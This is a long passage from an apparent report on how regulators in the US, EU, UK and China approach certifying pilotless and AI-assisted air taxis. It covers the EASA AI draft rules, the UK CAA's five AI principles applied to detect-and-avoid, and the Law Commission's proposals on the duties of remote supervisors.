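The eVTOL Integration Pilot Program lets companies fly limited passenger and cargo missions before their aircraft have type certificates. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced eight projects in March 2026, chosen from 30 applications. Six state transport departments, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, and the City of Albuquerque lead the projects, with manufacturers as partners.

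Such a programme lets the FAA permit one aircraft on a few routes while its manufacturer gathers the evidence for general approval. Archer's chief executive compared this with how Waymo introduced its driverless taxis, starting in a few areas and then expanding. The programme does not replace type certification. A company also needs FAA permission for the particular aircraft and operation, such as the experimental certificates Archer has used.

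Most of the projects concern piloted aircraft, but New Atlas identified autonomous work in two. Albuquerque's project with Reliable Robotics focuses on early progress in autonomous operations, and North Carolina's includes an autonomous operation that would extend into Virginia. Wisk is a partner in the Texas project, along with Archer, Beta Technologies and Joby, but participating does not permit it to carry passengers without a pilot.

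Duffy expected commercial flights in the summer of 2026, but nobody had bought an air taxi ticket by 1 December. Companies have made demonstration and cargo flights in the meantime. On 30 October, a Joby air taxi and a Beta electric aeroplane flew from St. Petersburg to Tampa in about 20 minutes, according to AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026). Joby used what AIN called a "conforming prototype", a term for an aircraft that matches the design under FAA review, which does not imply FAA certification.

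Beta said its aeroplanes had made 14 flights in the Florida project and covered nearly 700 nautical miles. At 100 knots, that is about seven hours of flying, far too little to measure a failure rate. Flights like these are better for testing charging, noise, ground handling and air traffic procedures. They can also reveal mistaken planning assumptions. For example, a diversion might take longer than planned because the nearest charger does not fit the aircraft.

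### Automated flight rules

A pilotless aircraft also has to operate under the existing visual or instrument flight rules, which rely on a pilot to look out for traffic or follow a controller's clearances. Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025) proposes a third set of rules, under which aircraft and ground systems would exchange data and manage conflicts automatically.

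Both crewed and uncrewed aircraft could use the new rules. Each aircraft would need precise navigation, surveillance of surrounding traffic, and a detect-and-avoid system. It would also have to share what it is about to do, such as level off or turn, and other equipment would check that it then did it. Busier airspace would require more, including shared flight paths and automatic allocation of landing slots. Automated flights could share existing airspace with other traffic or use a new type, Class X, reserved for automated flight rules.

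This would help in the second half of the sample flight, when the destination closes. A traffic service could offer the air taxi a landing slot at another vertiport and send its new path to nearby aircraft. With spoken clearances alone, ten air taxis would have to wait their turn while supervisors and controllers talked.

Boeing says the proposal is not meant to impose new requirements on visual and instrument flights, so the light aeroplane could continue to broadcast nothing. The air taxi would have no shared plan to check the pilot's flight against, and would still have to find the aeroplane with its own sensors or receive its position from a radar on the ground. This is why the proposal requires surveillance of aircraft that do not cooperate.

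An existing air traffic service or a private company could run the automated traffic service. SkyGrid, which Archer bought from Boeing along with Wisk, has published the proposal on its website. If Archer supplied both the aircraft and the traffic service, regulators would need to make sure competing operators had equal access to routes and landing slots.

The proposal is the industry's vision, not an FAA rule. ICAO sets the basic rules of the air, so wide international use would need agreement among governments as well as changes in US law. Until then, a company can fly under instrument flight rules, as Wisk's simulated aircraft did, or ask the FAA for exceptions for its operation.

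### How the EU's AI Act applies to aircraft

The EU's general law on AI entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the law sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Under the Act's general conformity procedure, the supplier of a high-risk AI system assesses it, sometimes with an outside body, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies a CE mark. Many people assume that aircraft makers with such systems must follow this procedure, and iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, a software vendor's guide, says that all high-risk aviation AI will need the mark and declaration before use.

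Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts products covered by certain sector laws, including the EU's basic aviation regulation, from most of the Act's direct requirements. Article 108 instead amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. A developer would then prove compliance with those rules to EASA as part of the normal aircraft approval.

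Separate EU rules require CE marks for many small drones. An airline that uses AI to select job applicants may also have to follow the general procedure, since hiring is not an aviation safety function. For a neural network that helps land an air taxi, however, the important document is the one in which EASA turns the AI Act's general requirements into aviation rules.

### EASA's proposal of November 2025

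EASA published the first part of that work on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its plan for the whole project, has four parts. EASA first writes general requirements, then acceptable ways to meet them. It then adapts the rules for the aviation fields named in Article 108, and finally those for other fields, such as airports. The plan lists 17 sets of rules that may need changes, including those for aircraft design, pilot licensing and air taxis.

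NPA 2025-07 deals with the general requirements. *Christmas Challenge*, a blog summary, says that they cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems, in which AI assists people or works with them under their oversight. According to the summary, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, combinations of AI techniques with a high safety impact, and AI tools that check other systems without an independent human check. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirmed that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not allow continuous learning in safety-related ones.

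Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser would probably fit within these limits because its failure would do little harm. A network that lands a pilotless air taxi would exceed them, because a wrong position estimate could cause a fatal crash.

The draft would cover software that proposes alternative landing sites, but only while the radio link works. Once the link fails and the software has to choose a site alone, it is at Level 3.

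The third issue of EASA's concept paper explores Level 3. Its comment period ended on 12 August 2026. EASA said this was the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, and that it would then consolidate the guidance. The head of training at a flight school, FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no Level 2 or Level 3A approvals before 2035 and expected Level 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are his account of EASA's expectations and not a fixed timetable.

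### Responses to the European proposal

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says people should remain the only decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also opposes systems whose reasoning nobody can follow and wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft equipment.

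The association's position conflicts with Level 2, where AI can act unless a person overrides it. It would also rule out a learned detect-and-avoid function on a pilotless aircraft, because a remote supervisor may not have time to decide. EASA's answer is to keep AI out of the most critical functions for now and to require human oversight, explanations and monitoring in service.

Pilots already let some conventional software, such as the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, make urgent manoeuvres without their prior approval. This weakens the argument that a person must make every decision. The association has a stronger case when it asks for AI to meet existing standards, because no regulator has yet found a general way to show that a learned function meets the strictest of them.

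The second proposal matters more to developers because EASA says it will link the general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA planned to publish it in 2026, but an EASA paper for a conference in early September listed only the first proposal and the new concept paper among the agency's recent work on AI. Until EASA completes that link, developers have a draft description of trustworthy AI but no finished process for using it to get a type certificate.

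### A comparison of the three approaches

The table compares what each regulator has settled for a pilotless passenger aircraft. The Chinese column uses the original 2023 data sheet.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety target | No failure rate in the data sheet; strict limits on where and when the aircraft flies | Four levels set by an aircraft's seats and weight; requirements for a design without a cockpit depend on the project | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures of VTOL aircraft with commercial passengers |
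| Machine learning | No separate heading in the special conditions | Case by case, under the FAA's roadmap | Draft requirements for Levels 1 and 2, without catastrophic functions |
| Human role | At least two remote operators, with the aircraft in sight | One supervisor for three aircraft is Wisk's aim, not an approved ratio | Human oversight in the draft; remote or absent users only in the concept paper |
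| Public evidence | Special conditions, data sheet and company flight counts | General guidance and company announcements | Draft rules and published guidance |

China has gone furthest in approving an aircraft, and the EU has gone furthest in specifying what evidence should support an AI system. Following every European document on training data would not be enough to get an air taxi approved. EHang has an approved air taxi, but its documents offer little help to someone developing a neural network.

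Little information is public in any of the three places. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep detailed designs confidential, but regulators could publish the number of tests, the kinds of failure they covered and the assumptions about the remote crew without revealing trade secrets. CAAC's data sheet is a good start because it discloses that the aircraft was first approved for daylight flights within sight of its crew.

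### Could one regulator accept another's approval?

A manufacturer that wants to sell an aircraft abroad normally asks the importing country's regulator to validate its type certificate. That regulator compares its own requirements with those used for the original certification, then reviews the differences and any unusual features. Agreements between the United States and the EU let each side rely on much of the other's work. Both have aviation safety agreements with China. An agreement can save a manufacturer from repeating a test, but the importing regulator can still reject a design that does not meet its requirements.

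EASA could probably use Chinese data on the EH216-S's frame strength or motor output if it trusted how EHang had collected them. It would also need evidence that each catastrophic failure condition meets its 10⁻⁹ limit. Because no figure is public, the Chinese certificate alone cannot show this, though the aircraft may meet the limit.

Evidence about the control link would be harder to transfer. The EH216-S link runs over a mobile phone network, so its coverage and delays depend on local masts, buildings and other users. A link that works in a park in Hefei could fail behind a hill in Switzerland. EHang would need new measurements, and the remote crew might need a different plan for losing the link.

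Hong Kong regulates its own civil aviation and has been cautious about pilotless aircraft, even though EHang already holds mainland certificates. EHang began validation flights in Hong Kong in August 2026 under a government trial, and said the results would help to develop rules for pilotless flights. The trial suggests that the mainland certificates left some questions open.

EHang wants to speed up foreign approvals through its Fast Track programme. The company says its certificates and operating experience could cut the process from years to months, and Wu reports that Sri Lanka is the first country to take part. A regulator with few specialists may reasonably rely on CAAC's technical work, since repeating all of it would be expensive. But if several countries accept the same certificate without reviewing the evidence behind it, their approvals are not independent evidence that the aircraft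 is safe.

Some countries may accept US approvals more readily than others do. The aviation authorities of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand have a joint roadmap for certifying advanced air mobility aircraft, with mutual acceptance as a goal. The EU and China are not part of that group.

A European review of an aircraft such as Wisk's would depend on whether any critical function uses machine learning. If Wisk relied on hand-written software, EASA could examine the usual evidence on requirements, code and testing, though it would still have to assess the lack of a cockpit. If Wisk used a neural network to land the aircraft and the FAA approved it through a special agreement, EASA's current draft would contain no matching requirements, because it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

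Getting a second regulator's approval could be simpler for a system that only advises a pilot. Evidence about its data and training prepared for European regulators would help with an FAA application, and error tests done for the FAA would help with a European one. The developer would still have to fill any gaps. For example, if the first approval covered only Florida, the test set might need snow added.

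Neither kind of certificate would by itself let a company run the same service in both places. A regulator that accepted the aircraft could still require every supervisor to hold a pilot's licence, or require one supervisor for each flight instead of one for every three, which would triple the number of supervisors the operator had planned for.

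## What would the UK CAA's five AI principles demand of a pilotless flight?

A company wanting to run the sample flight in Britain would apply to the CAA. The CAA is still preparing rules for air taxis with a pilot on board, and for pilotless ones it offers principles instead of detailed requirements. Its 12-page *Building Trust in AI* (2024) sets out five principles and applies each to four examples, including a detect-and-avoid function.

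### Origin and legal weight

The principles started at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that work together on economic policy. The UK government proposed a similar set in its 2023 white paper on AI and asked existing regulators to apply it in their own fields. The CAA adapted the government's version to aviation, with help from government departments, other UK regulators and foreign aviation authorities.

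The CAA wants innovators to use the principles when they prepare to deal with a regulator, and its own staff to use them in training and in writing new policies, standards and means of compliance. The principles have to suit all of the CAA's work, so the other three examples are automated air traffic management, sorting safety reports and writing exam questions for pilots.

The text mostly discusses AI, but the CAA intends it to cover high levels of autonomy too. The principles therefore apply to a detect-and-avoid function that acts on its own, even if engineers wrote every rule by hand.

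The principles are guidance, so following them is not enough to win approval, and ignoring them does not in itself break a law. In 2024 the CAA expected each of its departments to use the principles in new or amended policies and regulations, as demand and resources allowed. It did not expect an overarching power or requirement for AI in aviation. Applicants should still prepare to show how they meet the principles, because CAA staff are likely to base their questions on them.

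The CAA's detect-and-avoid example concerns a remotely piloted aircraft and does not mention passengers. This section's applications to the sample flight, and the evidence suggested for each, are inferred from the principles and are not CAA policy.

### Safety, security and robustness

In the CAA's example, the system meets target levels of safety for collisions and for loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer than they should). Nobody can modify the system or tamper with it. It copes with changes in weather, visibility, traffic density and the behaviour of other aircraft. The CAA adds that an applicant needs clearly defined targets and a way to show that the system always meets them.

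The CAA gives no figures, so the applicant would have to propose some. Suppose it chooses a limit of 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour and estimates that each air taxi will be on a collision course with another aircraft once every 10,000 hours. The detect-and-avoid function may then fail in at most one such encounter in 100,000:

10⁻⁴ encounters per hour × 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter = 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour

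To show with 95% confidence that the function fails in no more than one encounter in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure, which only a simulator could supply. If collision courses were ten times as common over a busy city, the limit would be one failure in a million encounters, and the applicant would need about three million without a failure. The same software could meet the target on one route and miss it on another, so the evidence has to include a traffic estimate for each route.

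The simulated traffic should include aircraft that broadcast nothing, like the light aeroplane. In its air traffic example, the CAA expects the system to identify airspace users who do not cooperate and to reduce the danger they cause. An air taxi carrying passengers should meet at least that standard.

For security, the applicant has to consider deliberate attacks. For example, someone could broadcast the position of an aeroplane that does not exist and make the air taxi turn towards a real one. The applicant could show that the aircraft checks broadcasts against its own radar and rejects software without a valid digital signature. The applicant could also hire outside specialists to attack the system and report the results. The principle also covers misuse, which on a flight without crew includes a passenger trying to open the door or pressing every button in the cabin.

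### Transparency and explainability

The CAA wants the manufacturer to be able to explain how the detect-and-avoid system works in every operating mode. The remote pilot and the operator should be able to find out when, how and why it manoeuvred the aircraft, both at the time and afterwards. The system should also record its detections and decisions.

During the encounter with the light aeroplane, the explanation has to be very short, for example "Traffic from the right, same height, not broadcasting. Turning right." The supervisor has no time to check this before the aircraft turns, but can learn from it why the aircraft left its route. The supervisor may need to know that a few minutes later, when the destination closes and battery energy matters.

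An accident investigator needs much more detail. In the worst case, the function would never have detected the aeroplane, so a record of its detections and decisions would contain nothing about it. The applicant should therefore store the raw sensor data as well. A camera that takes ten one-megabyte images a second would produce about 9 gigabytes on a 15-minute flight. If 1,000 air taxis each carried one such camera and flew 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 72 million gigabytes annually. Because of this volume, an operator would probably keep everything for a short time and then save only the flights that led to an alert, a report or a complaint.

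If the turn came from hand-written rules, an engineer can use the recording to find the rule that triggered it. If it came from a learned function, the engineer could replay the recording with the aeroplane moved or removed and see whether the function still turns. These replays show which parts of the scene affected the decision, but not how the function would respond to a scene nobody has replayed.

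Under this principle, the CAA notes that machine learning can produce software that even an experienced engineer cannot understand. It warns that if a high-risk aviation system is not explainable or transparent enough, "it will not be approved for use". The warning begins "It may be proposed that", so it describes a possible policy and not a rule in force. The CAA also expects the standard to change as people find new ways to explain learned systems.

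The warning still matters for a pilotless air taxi, because a network that lands one is among the highest-risk kinds of aviation software. The CAA has not said how it would measure whether an explanation is sufficient, so a company that started building such a network now could spend years on it and then find that the CAA would not accept it.

The company could reduce this risk by using machine learning only to detect the aeroplane in camera images, and hand-written rules to choose the turn. An engineer could then explain exactly why the air taxi turned after detecting an aeroplane in that position, and could use the radar recording to check whether the aeroplane was really there. This might satisfy the CAA, because its *Strategy for Regulating AI and Advanced Automation in Aerospace* (2024) says the CAA is unlikely to certify specific algorithms or models. The CAA plans to assess the software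 systems that contain them and what those systems are for.

An applicant should also test whether its explanations help supervisors understand the aircraft. It could show supervisors 200 recorded encounters, half of them with explanations, and ask what the aircraft will do next and how much battery margin it has left. If their answers are no more accurate with the explanations, the messages only give supervisors more to read.

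### Fairness and bias

For the CAA, fairness means complying with the law, not discriminating against people or organisations, and not creating unfair commercial outcomes. In its detect-and-avoid example, the CAA addresses only legal compliance. It says the design and operation comply with the rules and product standards for remotely piloted aircraft and, where appropriate, with the UK Rules of the Air.

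Under those rules, when two powered aircraft converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right normally has to give way. If the light aeroplane comes from the right, the air taxi must turn. If it comes from the left, its pilot should give way but may not have seen the air taxi. Both aircraft must try to avoid a collision, whichever has right of way. The applicant could provide simulations of both cases, including some in which the light aeroplane's pilot does nothing or turns the wrong way.

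Bias can also affect collision avoidance, which the CAA's example does not mention. Suppose a learned camera function detects 99.9% of light aeroplanes in time but only 97% of gliders, which are slim and often white. If gliders make up 5% of the traffic, the overall detection rate is about 99.8%, yet the function is 30 times as likely to miss a glider as a light aeroplane. Powered aircraft normally have to give way to gliders, so the air taxi would also break the Rules of the Air more often when it encounters them. The applicant should report results separately for each kind of aircraft, because the overall rate hides these differences.

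The general principle also covers passengers. A deaf passenger would miss a recorded announcement about the diversion, and a passenger who uses a wheelchair might need help to get out after an emergency landing, with no crew on board to give it. Written messages and lights in the cabin would solve the first problem. Evacuation is harder, and the applicant would need trials that include disabled passengers and an estimate of how long ground staff would take to reach each landing site.

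Commercial fairness could affect where the air taxi lands after the destination closes. In its air traffic example, the CAA says the system should not let one airline unfairly monopolise the airspace. Software that chooses landing sites could similarly favour its own company's pads even when a rival's is closer. The applicant could publish its criteria for choosing pads and log those the software rejected.

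### Accountability and governance

The CAA applies fairness to the system and accountability to the organisations behind it. In its example, it is clear before any collision or loss of separation who is responsible, which depends on the autonomy level assigned to the system. The manufacturer and operator also update the software regularly and have procedures for finding and fixing faults.

The autonomy level differs between functions on the sample flight, so an applicant cannot name one responsible party for the whole flight and would need to assign responsibility for each function. The table shows one possible allocation, using the JARUS grades from the earlier analysis.

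| Function | JARUS level | Who decides | Possible division of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the light aeroplane | 4 | Software | Manufacturer for the manoeuvre; operator for clean sensors and current software |
| Choosing a landing site, radio link working | 1 or 2 | Supervisor | Operator for the supervisor's training and workload; manufacturer for the accuracy of the options on the screen |
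| Choosing a landing site, radio link lost | 5 | Software | Manufacturer for the choice; operator for up-to-date information about the pads |
| Landing | 3 | Software, but the supervisor can cancel | Manufacturer for the landing; operator for giving the supervisor enough time and information to cancel |

Responsibility for choosing a landing site changes as soon as the link fails. After an accident, investigators would need to know whether the supervisor could still have sent a command, so the aircraft and the control room should each record when they lost contact.

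Tying accountability to the autonomy level could also encourage a company to choose a level that protects it. A company that grades the landing as supervised can blame the supervisor for failing to cancel a bad one. But in the arrangement that Martos and Duerksen recommend, the supervisor may have only about ten seconds to check the landing area and decide. The CAA should ask for trials showing that supervisors can recognise a dangerous landing and cancel it in the time they have. If they can't, the manufacturer or operator should remain accountable whatever level the company assigns.

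At level 5 nobody can intervene, and the CAA's examples are less helpful. For automated air traffic management (ATM), the CAA lists "the ATM system itself" among those that could be accountable. This is hard to reconcile with its summary of the principle, which calls for someone to be responsible for an AI's actions. Software cannot compensate a victim or reorganise a maintenance department, so an applicant should name an accountable organisation for every level 5 function. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing the separate question of how the law should divide liability.

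The evidence for this principle mostly concerns how the company works. An applicant could supply the name of the manager responsible for each function, the maintenance schedule, and records of how long it took to fix past faults. A company that took eight months to fix a known sensor fault in testing would have trouble arguing that it will fix one in a week once it carries passengers.

### Contestability and redress

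The CAA wants people to be able to contest outcomes, but doesn't expect them to contest every output. Its example is a hypothetical system that adjusts an aircraft's control surfaces every nanosecond, producing a billion outputs a second, too many for anyone to dispute individually. But if together those outputs pitch the aircraft up and turn it 35 degrees left to avoid another aircraft, the CAA thinks that manoeuvre will probably need to be contestable, particularly after an incident.

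Real flight computers work much more slowly. If the air taxi's computer sent 100 commands a second, it would send 90,000 during the 15-minute sample flight. People might want to contest four outcomes: the turn, the diversion, the choice of a new pad and the landing.

In the detect-and-avoid example, operators, other airspace users, authorities and the public can contest the system's decisions. The manufacturer also has to put resolving disputes ahead of work unrelated to safety. After the sample flight, the pilot of the light aeroplane might complain that the air taxi passed only 100 metres away, while the air taxi's log recorded 160 metres. That log comes from the sensors in dispute, so a fair review would need another source, such as a ground radar or a GPS recording from the light aeroplane.

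Nobody can contest the turn before it happens, because the aircraft has only seconds to make it. A complaint can still lead to a correction before the next flight. The record of each flight is therefore essential, and an operator that deletes sensor data after a week should tell people they have a week to complain.

In its summary of the principle, the CAA promises help for people harmed by an AI decision, but its detect-and-avoid example covers only questions, disputes and their resolution. It does not specify what redress an injured passenger or a frightened pilot should receive. As the CAA says, aviation already has an extensive system for reporting and investigating incidents. That system is mainly for preventing future accidents, so an individual with a complaint would still need a separate route.

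An applicant could offer a public contact point, a deadline for replies and a reviewer who did not work on the function in dispute. It could also publish how many complaints it receives each year and how many lead to a change in the software or procedures.

### No failure rate, test method or order of priority

The principles set out which subjects an applicant should cover, but not how much evidence is enough. Two companies could choose targets for collision risk that differ by a factor of 100, test their systems in different simulators, and both claim to have met the first principle. For an air taxi, the certification rules would have to set the failure limit and the accepted tests.

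The principles can also conflict. In the detect-and-avoid example, nobody can modify the system, even on purpose, yet the manufacturer and operator must update its software regularly. Taken literally, these requirements contradict each other, but the CAA presumably means that only authorised people may change the system, and only through a controlled process. Transparency can conflict with security, because a detailed public account of how the sensors work would help someone deceive them.

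A harder conflict arises when the system that performs best is difficult to explain. Suppose an air taxi is on a collision course once every 10,000 hours. A hand-written detect-and-avoid function fails in one of every 1,000 such encounters, and a learned function fails in one of every 10,000. A fleet that flies two million hours a year would have a collision about every five years with the hand-written function and about every 50 years with the learned one, so choosing the function that engineers can explain would lead to about nine more collisions over 50 years.

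That comparison depends on the learned function's failure rate being correct. If its tests left out haze or low sun, the real rate could be far worse than one in 10,000, and examining an explanation of its decisions is one way engineers could discover this. The CAA says that the ability to describe a system's safety is closely linked to how transparent and explainable the system is, but it does not say what to do when a function has excellent test results and a poor explanation.

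Passengers would be better off if regulators gave priority to safety and treated explanations as part of the evidence for it. In this example, though, neither function comes close to 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour on its own, so the developer would need further protection with either. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025), in a notice on AI in safety-critical air systems, suggests one form of protection, a conventional safety monitor, as in run-time assurance. Engineers can explain the monitor's decisions even when they cannot explain those of the learned function.

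The CAA has good reasons to keep the principles general. It wants to assess many kinds of AI consistently and adapt as the technology develops. A collision rate would be meaningless for software that writes exam questions, and a test method written for 2024's neural networks could be out of date before the first pilotless air taxi is ready. The CAA (2024) also follows the government's view that overly restrictive rules could hold back innovation and economic growth.

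General principles are useful early on, when a developer is choosing sensors and deciding what to record. Before fixing the design and paying for millions of simulated encounters, the developer needs to know which results the regulator will accept. The CAA always intended to develop policies and means of compliance from the principles, so how well the approach works depends on how quickly it does this.

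### From principles to policy, 2024 to 2026

The CAA published its AI strategy in November 2024. The strategy has an overall framework, which includes the five principles, and separate plans for regulating AI and using it inside the CAA. It also proposed a central team to coordinate this work and report to the government on how the CAA was applying the principles.

The CAA plans to regulate AI under existing rules wherever possible, and to amend guidance and means of compliance before asking for new laws. Like the FAA and EASA, it favours machine-learned systems that do not change in service.

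According to the plan, methods for establishing trust in AI, such as verification, testing and explanation, are not yet mature for most uses in aerospace. The CAA scheduled research and an analysis of existing standards first, after which it would review its regulations and prepare for new rules between 2026 and 2028. Explaining machine-learned systems was one of its possible research subjects, so in late 2024 the CAA was still looking for the methods that a developer would need in order to avoid a refusal.

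The CAA's *Protecting Consumers in a Future World of AI-Enabled Aviation* (April 2025) pairs each AI principle with an older consumer protection principle. It pairs safety with quality, transparency with information and education, fairness with access and choice, accountability with consumers' economic interests, and contestability with consumer rights. Under each pair it lists questions for companies, such as how they tell consumers about their use of AI and how they ensure timely responses to complaints. The CAA calls the questions starting points, not exhaustive requirements.

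The guidance mentions chatbots and automated booking as AI that consumers already use. For the sample flight, it would require the operator to tell passengers before they pay that nobody on board can fly the aircraft, and what the supervisor can and cannot do. The operator should also explain what happens if the radio link fails. A recorded message in the air would come too late for passengers to decide whether to fly.

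Policy on the aircraft themselves has moved more slowly. In February 2026 the CAA's chair, Sir Stephen Hillier, told three ministers that the regulator had made AI in aerospace a strategic priority for 2026/27. According to his letter, the CAA's *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a survey of how the industry uses AI and a review of how different regulators oversee it would finish in September 2026. In early 2027 the CAA would publish "proportionate initial regulatory guidance" for each of its functions, as appropriate.

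As of mid-2026, the CAA's AI web page still described the regulator as exploring how existing rules apply to AI and where it might need more guidance, and listed no AI requirements specific to aircraft. A developer in Britain therefore had five principles, a strategy and some questions about consumers, but no accepted way to show that a learned detect-and-avoid or landing function was safe. The 2027 guidance may help, but its description as "initial" suggests that detailed requirements for the most critical functions will take longer.

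### Certifying an air taxi in the UK

The UK is much further along with piloted air taxis. The CAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* (2025), a plan for eVTOL regulation, aims to have the rules and internal systems ready for initial commercial passenger flights by the end of 2028. It covers only aircraft with a pilot on board and leaves autonomous eVTOLs out of scope "for the moment".

A manufacturer can either apply for a UK type certificate or ask the CAA to validate a foreign one. The CAA has adopted UK.SC.VTOL Issue 2, its version of EASA's special condition for VTOL aircraft, as the certification basis. The CAA's *Policy framework for new types of Vertical Take-Off and Landing (VTOL) aircraft* (2025) notes that the means of compliance already include cyber security, so the applicant would have to produce some of the evidence for the first AI principle anyway.

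The UK does not yet have all the rules that commercial operations at scale require, so a type certificate alone would not be enough to start a service. The CAA proposes to adapt its existing regulations on maintenance, pilot licences, flight operations and aerodromes. Commercial pilots would need a commercial or airline transport licence and a rating for the aircraft they fly. The CAA consulted on the proposals from November 2025 to January 2026 and planned to send its recommendations to the Department for Transport during 2026. The government and Parliament then have to turn them into law.

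A pilotless air taxi could use the same certification basis as a piloted one for its structure, motors and battery. It would need further requirements for the functions that replace the pilot. The proposed licensing rules do not clearly provide for a remote supervisor.

The CAA has also given different impressions of when it will take this up. Its September 2025 plan puts "further types of operation" in the period beyond 2030. In the consultation two months later, the CAA said it expected remotely piloted or autonomous aircraft to emerge "beyond the 2030s", which literally means 2040 or later. It may have meant beyond 2030, but the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to invest in Britain.

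### The 2030 target for an autonomous demonstration

In March 2024, a month after the CAA published its AI principles, the Department for Transport (2024) announced the Future of Flight Action Plan, which it had agreed with industry. The plan included dates for piloted and pilotless flying taxis.

| Target in the 2024 plan | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| First piloted flying taxi flight by 2026 | Vertical Aerospace has flown a full-scale prototype with a pilot, but only on test flights |
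| Regular services by 2028 | The CAA aims to have the rules ready by the end of 2028; Vertical hopes to certify its aircraft that year |
| Demonstrations of autonomous flying taxis without a pilot on board by 2030 | The CAA's current work on eVTOL rules does not cover them |

The British company Vertical is developing the VX4, a four-passenger eVTOL. In 2025 the CAA gave it a Permit to Fly, an approval for aircraft without a type certificate, which let it test over the Cotswolds for the first time. In April 2026, according to AIN, Vertical announced a piloted transition from vertical take-off to wing-borne cruise. This meets the first target only if a test flight counts as a flying taxi flight.

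The second target already looks doubtful. Aerospace Testing International reported in September 2025 that Vertical was aiming for certification in 2028. If the CAA's rules also arrive at the end of that year, an operator would have almost no time to get its own approval and start regular services before 2029.

Britain could still meet the target for a pilotless demonstration, because a demonstration requires much less than a commercial service. The CAA says manufacturers may be able to run some tests without a pilot on board, with its agreement, under the UK's risk assessment method for drone operations. A foreign company could also bring an aircraft to the UK. In 2025 the CAA gave the American manufacturer Beta permission to fly a conventional electric aeroplane across the country. The Department for Transport has said that changes to safety regulations in 2026 will let the CAA grant exemptions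 in more circumstances, including tests of new types of aircraft.

The 2024 announcement does not require anyone to be on board, so an empty aircraft flying one route over fields by 2030 would meet its wording. Such a flight could provide useful evidence relevant to the principles, such as recordings of encounters with other aircraft and the explanations supervisors received. The CAA would need far more evidence before it could approve a pilotless flight carrying four passengers over a city.

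Commercial approval of pilotless flights is likely to take until well into the 2030s. The CAA gave itself more than three years, from September 2025 to the end of 2028, to prepare rules for piloted air taxis, and it could start from existing regulations for aeroplanes and helicopters. If it started on rules for pilotless aircraft in 2029 and worked at the same pace, it would finish in 2032. It would also have to solve problems that piloted aircraft do not raise, including how explainable a learned function must be.

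## Who is responsible, and who keeps watch after approval?

Rules for pilotless flights will also have to settle who takes over the pilot's legal duties. Aviation law makes one person, the pilot in command, responsible for the safe conduct of each flight, whether or not they are handling the controls. The pilot in command has the final say on board and, in an emergency, may break the rules of the air as far as safety requires.

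### Dividing up the commander's duties

On a commercial flight, UK law calls this person the commander. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, spent three years studying what should happen to the commander's duties when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. Its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), published on 20 May, recommends giving most of them to a remote pilot. In the table below, the rows on loading, passengers and reporting follow those recommendations, with the supervisor as the remote pilot. The other rows show one possible division of duties.

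| Commander's duty | Who or what could do the work | Who could hold the legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the aircraft is airworthy and correctly loaded | Vertiport staff and sensors on board | Supervisor |
| Avoid collisions | The detect-and-avoid function | Manufacturer for the design; operator for using and maintaining a suitable aircraft |
| Follow air traffic clearances | Supervisor by radio; software in the aircraft | Supervisor; the traffic service for correct information |
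| Break a rule in an emergency | Software, if the radio link has failed | Operator |
| Refuse a dangerously drunk passenger; make sure seat belts are fastened | Vertiport staff and cabin cameras | Supervisor |
| Authorise the restraint of a violent passenger | Other passengers | Supervisor, or the passengers themselves if they cannot reach the supervisor |
| Report accidents and near misses | The aircraft's recorder and the operator's safety staff | Supervisor |

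None of the candidates could take on every duty. A manufacturer does not know whether the luggage on a particular flight is strapped down, and a traffic service may be unaware of an aeroplane that broadcasts no signal. D-RisQ, a British company, opposed relying on traffic services in its response to a 2025 consultation, collected in the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2026). It argued that ground equipment will eventually lose power, so an autonomous aircraft must keep itself safe with equipment on board. Otherwise, it said, it would be hard to work out who was at fault after an accident.

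### A remote pilot who cannot steer

Under UK law, a person who monitors an uncrewed aircraft and can change its course at any time is its remote pilot. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. The Law Commission wants to keep this definition because it makes clear who is responsible. It considered creating a separate legal role of "flight supervisor" but thought it too early to say how the role would differ from a remote pilot's.

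The supervisor on the sample flight can order a diversion, so under this definition they are a remote pilot and would take on the commander's duties. These include acting to avert a collision, although the supervisor cannot steer and may have only seconds to respond. The Law Commission's first consultation paper, *Aviation autonomy* (2024), explains that a pilot who breaches this duty may commit a criminal offence but does not automatically have to pay damages. A fairer rule would limit the supervisor's duty to what the controls and the available time allow, and make the operator responsible for the rest. The Law Commission recommends reforming the criminal law on breaches of safety rules, partly because the defences are unclear.

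The supervisor's legal position could also change mid-flight. If the radio link fails two minutes before landing, nobody can intervene, and on a literal reading the flight becomes autonomous. The Law Commission found too little evidence to recommend a general rule on switching between the two kinds of flight. If the government allows switching, the Commission wants the rules to state who is responsible before, during and after the switch. For flights with no remote pilot, it thinks most duties should move to the operator, but considers the details too uncertain for a formal recommendation.

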